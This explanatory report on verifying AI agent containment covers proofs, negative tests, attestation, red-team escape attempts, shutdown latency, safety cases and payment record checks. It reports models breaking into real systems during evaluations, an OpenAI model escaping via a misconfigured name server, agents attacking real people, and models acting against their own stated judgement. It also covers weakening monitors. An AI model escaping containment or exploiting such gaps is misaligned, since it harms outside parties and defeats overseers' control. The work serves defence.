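The same three tests suit payments. A $5,000 transfer to a long-standing supplier with a matching invoice is very different from a $5,000 transfer to an account that first appeared that morning, but a spending cap treats them alike. AESP includes a similar but simple, fixed rule that sends first payments to the owner for review.

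## How containment can be verified

The $600 limit on losses from a hijacked payment agent holds only if the card issuer refuses payments above $200 a day. The agent's owner may trust the issuer to do this, but an insurer or a business partner may want evidence. "This agent is contained" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may barely support the others.

| Claim | Best available evidence | Who can check it | What they must still assume |
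|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism:** the design of the limit is sound | A proof that a computer has checked | Anyone with the code and the proof | The specification is right, and the hardware works |
| **Configuration:** this deployment has the settings its operator states | Tests in which forbidden actions fail, and signed evidence from hardware | The operator, and outsiders if the operator cooperates | No untested route is open, and nothing has changed since the check |
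| **Resistance:** the deployment withstands attempts to break it | Attacks by skilled people and strong models | The operator and the reviewers it invites | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
| **Effects:** what the agent did stayed within its limits | Records that somebody else keeps | Whoever can see those records | The records cover every way the agent could act |

### Proving that a mechanism is sound

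The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating system kernel developed in Australia. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do in response to each system call. They then used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the kernel's code can do nothing the specification doesn't allow:

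Behaviours(code) ⊆ Behaviours(specification).

This claim has the same form as the isolation claim and covers every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. Testing had found 16 defects in the code before the proof work began, and the proof work found another 144.

The correctness proof for the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. Linux, the kernel beneath most agent sandboxes, has tens of millions of lines, so a comparable proof would take far more work. This is a practical reason for Anderson's demand that a reference monitor be small, since such proofs are feasible only for small programs.

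A proof also depends on assumptions and covers only part of a system. In their 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the kernel's compiled code and showed that a suitably configured seL4 prevents programs from altering or reading one another's data, but it left out timing channels like those that OpenAI's agents used between microVMs. The proof doesn't cover software that runs on top of the kernel, such as a credential proxy. Even a correct kernel will let an agent contact any server if the settings allow it.

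Proving things about rules is much cheaper than proving things about a kernel. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing authorisation rules, has no loops, which makes it possible to translate a set of rules into a logical formula. A program called a solver can then look for a request that breaks some property. Suppose a company wants no single payment above $200. The solver searches for a request *r* such that

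Allow(*r*) and amount(*r*) > 200.

A solver can check a policy by searching for a request that violates a required property, such as a limit on refund size. If no such request exists, the property holds for every request. If somebody has added a rule that permits refunds of any size, the solver returns a $5,000 refund as a counterexample, and the company can fix the rule before an agent finds it. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox also has automated policy checking. In a sandbox, such checks are useful for finding unintended routes, such as a combination of permissions that lets a program write to a service it is only meant to read.

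The solver checks only the rules, so it can't detect a mistake in the information supplied with a request, such as a wrong running total, or a tool that does more than its description states. Its answer also assumes that the software applies the rules correctly. Cedar's developers proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, and they compare the production code with that model on large numbers of random inputs. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

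A great advantage of proofs is that any outsider with the code, the proof and a proof checker can repeat the check without trusting the people who wrote the code or the proof. But the outsider can't tell from the proof whether the operator's machine runs that code.

### Testing the configuration

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides the clearest case for testing a configuration. It describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the error. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. The earliest incidents were in April 2026, and Anthropic found them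 in late July after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs.

Both companies relied on an untested statement about the environment. A proof that the sandbox was unbreakable would not have helped, because no escape was necessary.

Uneventful runs do little to verify a configuration. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, before the incidents, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. One attempt to reach an outside address from the affected machines before the exercise started would probably have exposed the error immediately. A later, much larger search brought the number of cases to four, all in exercises from the same partner, according to The Next Web's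 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic also ran an automated search of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

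The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs in July 2026, agents used that access to act against real people outside the exercise. A test of the configuration would have passed, since the access was intended. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the exercises.

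#### Negative tests

A negative test attempts something forbidden and passes only if the attempt fails. For a sandbox, the test could be trying to open a file outside the project folder, contact an unlisted address, or use an expired token. For a payment agent, it could be trying to spend $201 on a card with a $200 limit.

A containment test has to run from the same place, and with the same permissions, as the agent's code. If an engineer tries a forbidden connection from a laptop, the result doesn't show whether it would be blocked on the server where the agent will run. A test run from the harness can also mislead, because the harness may be subject to different limits from the code it starts. A second test should confirm that permitted actions succeed, since a forbidden connection will also fail if the network is down.

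An update, a new tool or an engineer's temporary exception can also open a route that was closed last week. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox allows outbound connections only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

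Negative tests only check the escape routes that somebody thought to test. A test that only tried to load a web page would probably have missed the misconfigured name server that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September 2026. If tests cover 49 of 50 routes out, the results are the same whether the last one is open or closed.

A settings validator, such as the one GitHub released in September 2026, can catch some mistakes in the settings before anything runs, when they are easy to fix. It is a poor substitute for a negative test, though, because valid settings can still be the wrong ones, and software can fail to apply the right ones.

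#### Remote attestation

Negative tests mostly serve the operator. An outsider who can't log in to the operator's machine has to trust the operator's account of the results, and also has to trust that the tested machine is the one in use. Remote attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a distant machine is running, replaces part of that trust. The details vary between chips, but it usually works like this:

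1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine or virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
3. The outsider sends a random number, so that the operator can't reply with an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number.
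5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the software they expect.
6. If everything matches, the outsider can go ahead, for example by sending a credential in a form that only that machine can decrypt.

The comparison in step 5 is hard because a fingerprint is only a string of digits. To know which one to expect, somebody has to build the published source code and get exactly the same program, bit for bit. Many software projects can't yet be built so predictably. Without such a build, the outsider learns that the machine is running a particular program but not what the program does.

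A matching measurement shows only that the software is the expected software, which may still have flaws. It also describes the machine as it was at startup. If the program later downloads its policy file, the measurement doesn't cover the policy unless the designers arranged for it to. It doesn't cover equipment elsewhere either, so attestation might well have missed the error in Anthropic's evaluations if the open connection was a setting on the surrounding network.

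The outsider must also trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which they used to extract signing keys from fully updated servers. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, and manufacturers had treated physical attacks as out of scope for their chips' protections. That may be reasonable when a large cloud company owns the machine and has no interest in helping the operator cheat, but not when the operator owns it, because the party being checked then has the access the attack requires.

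### Trying to break it

A correctly configured sandbox may still contain a flaw, and the usual way to look for one is to have skilled people or models attack it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how OpenAI combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier between the whole computing cluster and the internet to contain models in training. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models try to get online or break through these barriers.

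Such tests are valuable when they find an escape, because a single one refutes the claim and shows engineers what to repair. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking agents did find ways out. Anthropic uses similar tests and asks its partners to do the same. Before an evaluation, the model to be evaluated examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants people to supervise these tests closely and run them without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

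A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability π that the sandbox has a serious flaw, and that testers would find such a flaw with probability *d*. After a test with no findings, the probability of a flaw is

π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + 1 − π).

If π is 50% and *d* is 60%, a clean test lowers the probability to about 29%. Few people would entrust much to a boundary with those odds. A second clean test, by an equally skilled and independent team, would lower it to about 14%. If the second team uses the same model and methods, it may miss the same flaws, so its clean result adds much less evidence.

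*d* is hard to estimate because it depends on the testers' skill, their time and how much they know about the system. It is also generally lower for subtle flaws than for obvious ones. OpenAI's testers had already found serious flaws, so a clean result from them would be stronger evidence than one from testers with no such record. Even so, it would apply only to the models of that month. A more capable model may find what they missed, which is a reason to test continually rather than treat any one result as final. The seL4 figures are another reason for caution, because the proof work found many defects that testing had missed.

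Testing a research sandbox doesn't show how well a model is contained when it works outside that sandbox. OpenAI keeps models behind barriers during research. After a required review of the model and its safeguards, employees can start using it in their ordinary work, where it can have access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, automatic classifiers and monitoring.

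#### Outside reviewers

An organisation that tests its own sandbox has reasons to stop looking for flaws early. Outside reviewers have fewer such reasons, but they can examine only what the organisation gives them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

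This gives reviewers much better access than a published report does. A reviewer who can ask an engineer how the company knew that a network was closed may learn that nobody checked, which is an important finding. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR has to rely on the company for complete records.

#### Testing the stop button

OpenAI also monitors its frontier models and can shut them down in case a boundary fails. The shutdown mechanism needs testing as much as the boundary does. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that during the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

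OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. An agent making two requests a second could make 70 in that time, compared with 18,000 in two and a half hours. The halt acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because those servers store the result when they check whether a job still has permission to run, and may briefly act on the stored result. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. The system also fails closed, meaning that the models stop if Control Room itself fails.

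OpenAI's 35-second halt time starts when a person or system decides to intervene. In the September incident, noticing the problem and acknowledging the alert could have taken up to 18 minutes in total, and a faster halt wouldn't have shortened that. Halting the model's output also doesn't necessarily end every program the agent has already started. Outsiders can't test any of this, so they have to trust OpenAI's figure.

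#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases, which each assess one system, from AI companies' safety frameworks, which set policy for a whole organisation. It argues that writing out the argument helps developers and outsiders spot its shortcomings, and that regulators could use safety cases to assess compliance.

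In a safety case for a training run, the top claim might be that the models can't harm outside systems. Claims about isolation, monitoring and the ability to halt the run would support it, each with its own evidence. If OpenAI had written a safety case before September, it would have included the claim that the run stops automatically after an alert, and a reviewer could have asked when anyone last tested that.

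OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet argue for the safety of AI as rigorously as for the safety of aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A safety case is also only as good as its evidence. If all the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, presenting it clearly makes those tests easier to question but no more independent.

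### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

A test in which the model behaves well shows little about whether its sandbox works. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without trying to leave the sandbox, the results would have been the same without one.

Good behaviour is relevant to a different claim, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. But even then it is hard to interpret, because a model may suspect that it is being tested, and evaluators can't tell whether it would behave as well if it didn't. In one of the exercises that Anthropic reviewed, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation rather than on the real internet, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

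Asking the model what it would do isn't enough to verify containment either. After AISI's July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

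Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count an attack on simulated people as important evidence even if the model knew they weren't real. The July incident supports this advice, because the model had reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real.

Monitoring a model as it works has a related weakness. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track the properties that monitors depend on and find that many are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing happened. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments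 must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, so evaluators must again show that the boundary itself holds.

### Checking the effects against someone else's records

An operator's own log can be an inaccurate or incomplete record of what an agent did, because the agent might have altered the log or acted by a route it doesn't cover. Some logs, including the one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, also record attempts but not their outcomes.

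Payments are easier to check than most actions, because someone else usually keeps a record of them for reasons of their own. Comparing the operator's log with the card issuer's record gives four possibilities:

| | In the issuer's record | Not in the issuer's record |
|---|---|---|
| **In the operator's log** | The payment went through | The issuer refused it, it failed on the way, or it is still pending |
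| **Not in the operator's log** | The log missed a route, or someone changed it | Neither record can reveal a payment from some other account |

The most worrying result is a payment that only the issuer recorded, because money has moved without the operator's software detecting it. Comparing the records requires care over timing and amounts, because a shop first asks the issuer to authorise a card payment and collects the money later, sometimes for a different sum, as when a customer adds a tip. Checks on a spending limit should use the amounts collected.

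Other records cover different parts of a payment. A separate signing service records everything it signs, but not necessarily whether the payment arrived. If the operator also runs that service, its records aren't independent of the operator's log. A public blockchain shows every completed transfer from an address, but not who controls the address or what the money was for. None of these records show whether the owner wanted the purchase.

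Records of effects also can't replace a test of the limit. If an agent has never tried to spend more than $150 in a day, its bank statements look the same whether or not the issuer enforces a $200 daily cap.

### One spending agent, seen from outside

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover losses above $600 for the agent with $10,000 in its account and a $200 daily limit at the card issuer. The agent's code runs in a Firecracker microVM, and a proxy holds the card token.

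| Claim | What the insurer could check today | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Firecracker's public code and record of known flaws, and the company's spending rules, if the company shares them | That Firecracker has no undiscovered flaw, and that the issuer's private software counts spending correctly |
| Configuration | An attestation of the software on the agent's machine, if the hardware supports it and the company cooperates | That the issuer has set the limit, and that no other card or bank transfer avoids it |
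| Resistance | A copy of Firecracker on the insurer's own machine, and any reports the company provides | That this deployment would hold against a stronger attacker |
| Effects | The issuer's statements, if the company or the issuer releases them | That the agent has no other account |

The company could easily settle the most important of these questions by trying a $201 payment and seeing whether the issuer declines it. It should also try two $150 payments in one day, because a cap on each payment would block the $201 payment but allow both of these. The insurer can't run this test without the company's card, but it could ask to watch, or ask the issuer to confirm the limit directly. For a maximum loss of $600, confirming the limit matters more than attesting the microVM, since the issuer's limit is meant to hold even if an attacker controls everything on the agent's machine.

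An outsider can check more if the agent spends from a smart contract on a public blockchain. If the company publishes the contract's source code, anyone can compile it and compare the result with the program on the blockchain. They can read the current spending limit, simulate a forbidden transfer, and add up every past payment. They can also find out whether someone can change the contract, in which case the limit is only as reliable as that person. They still can't tell whether the company has given the agent a second wallet.
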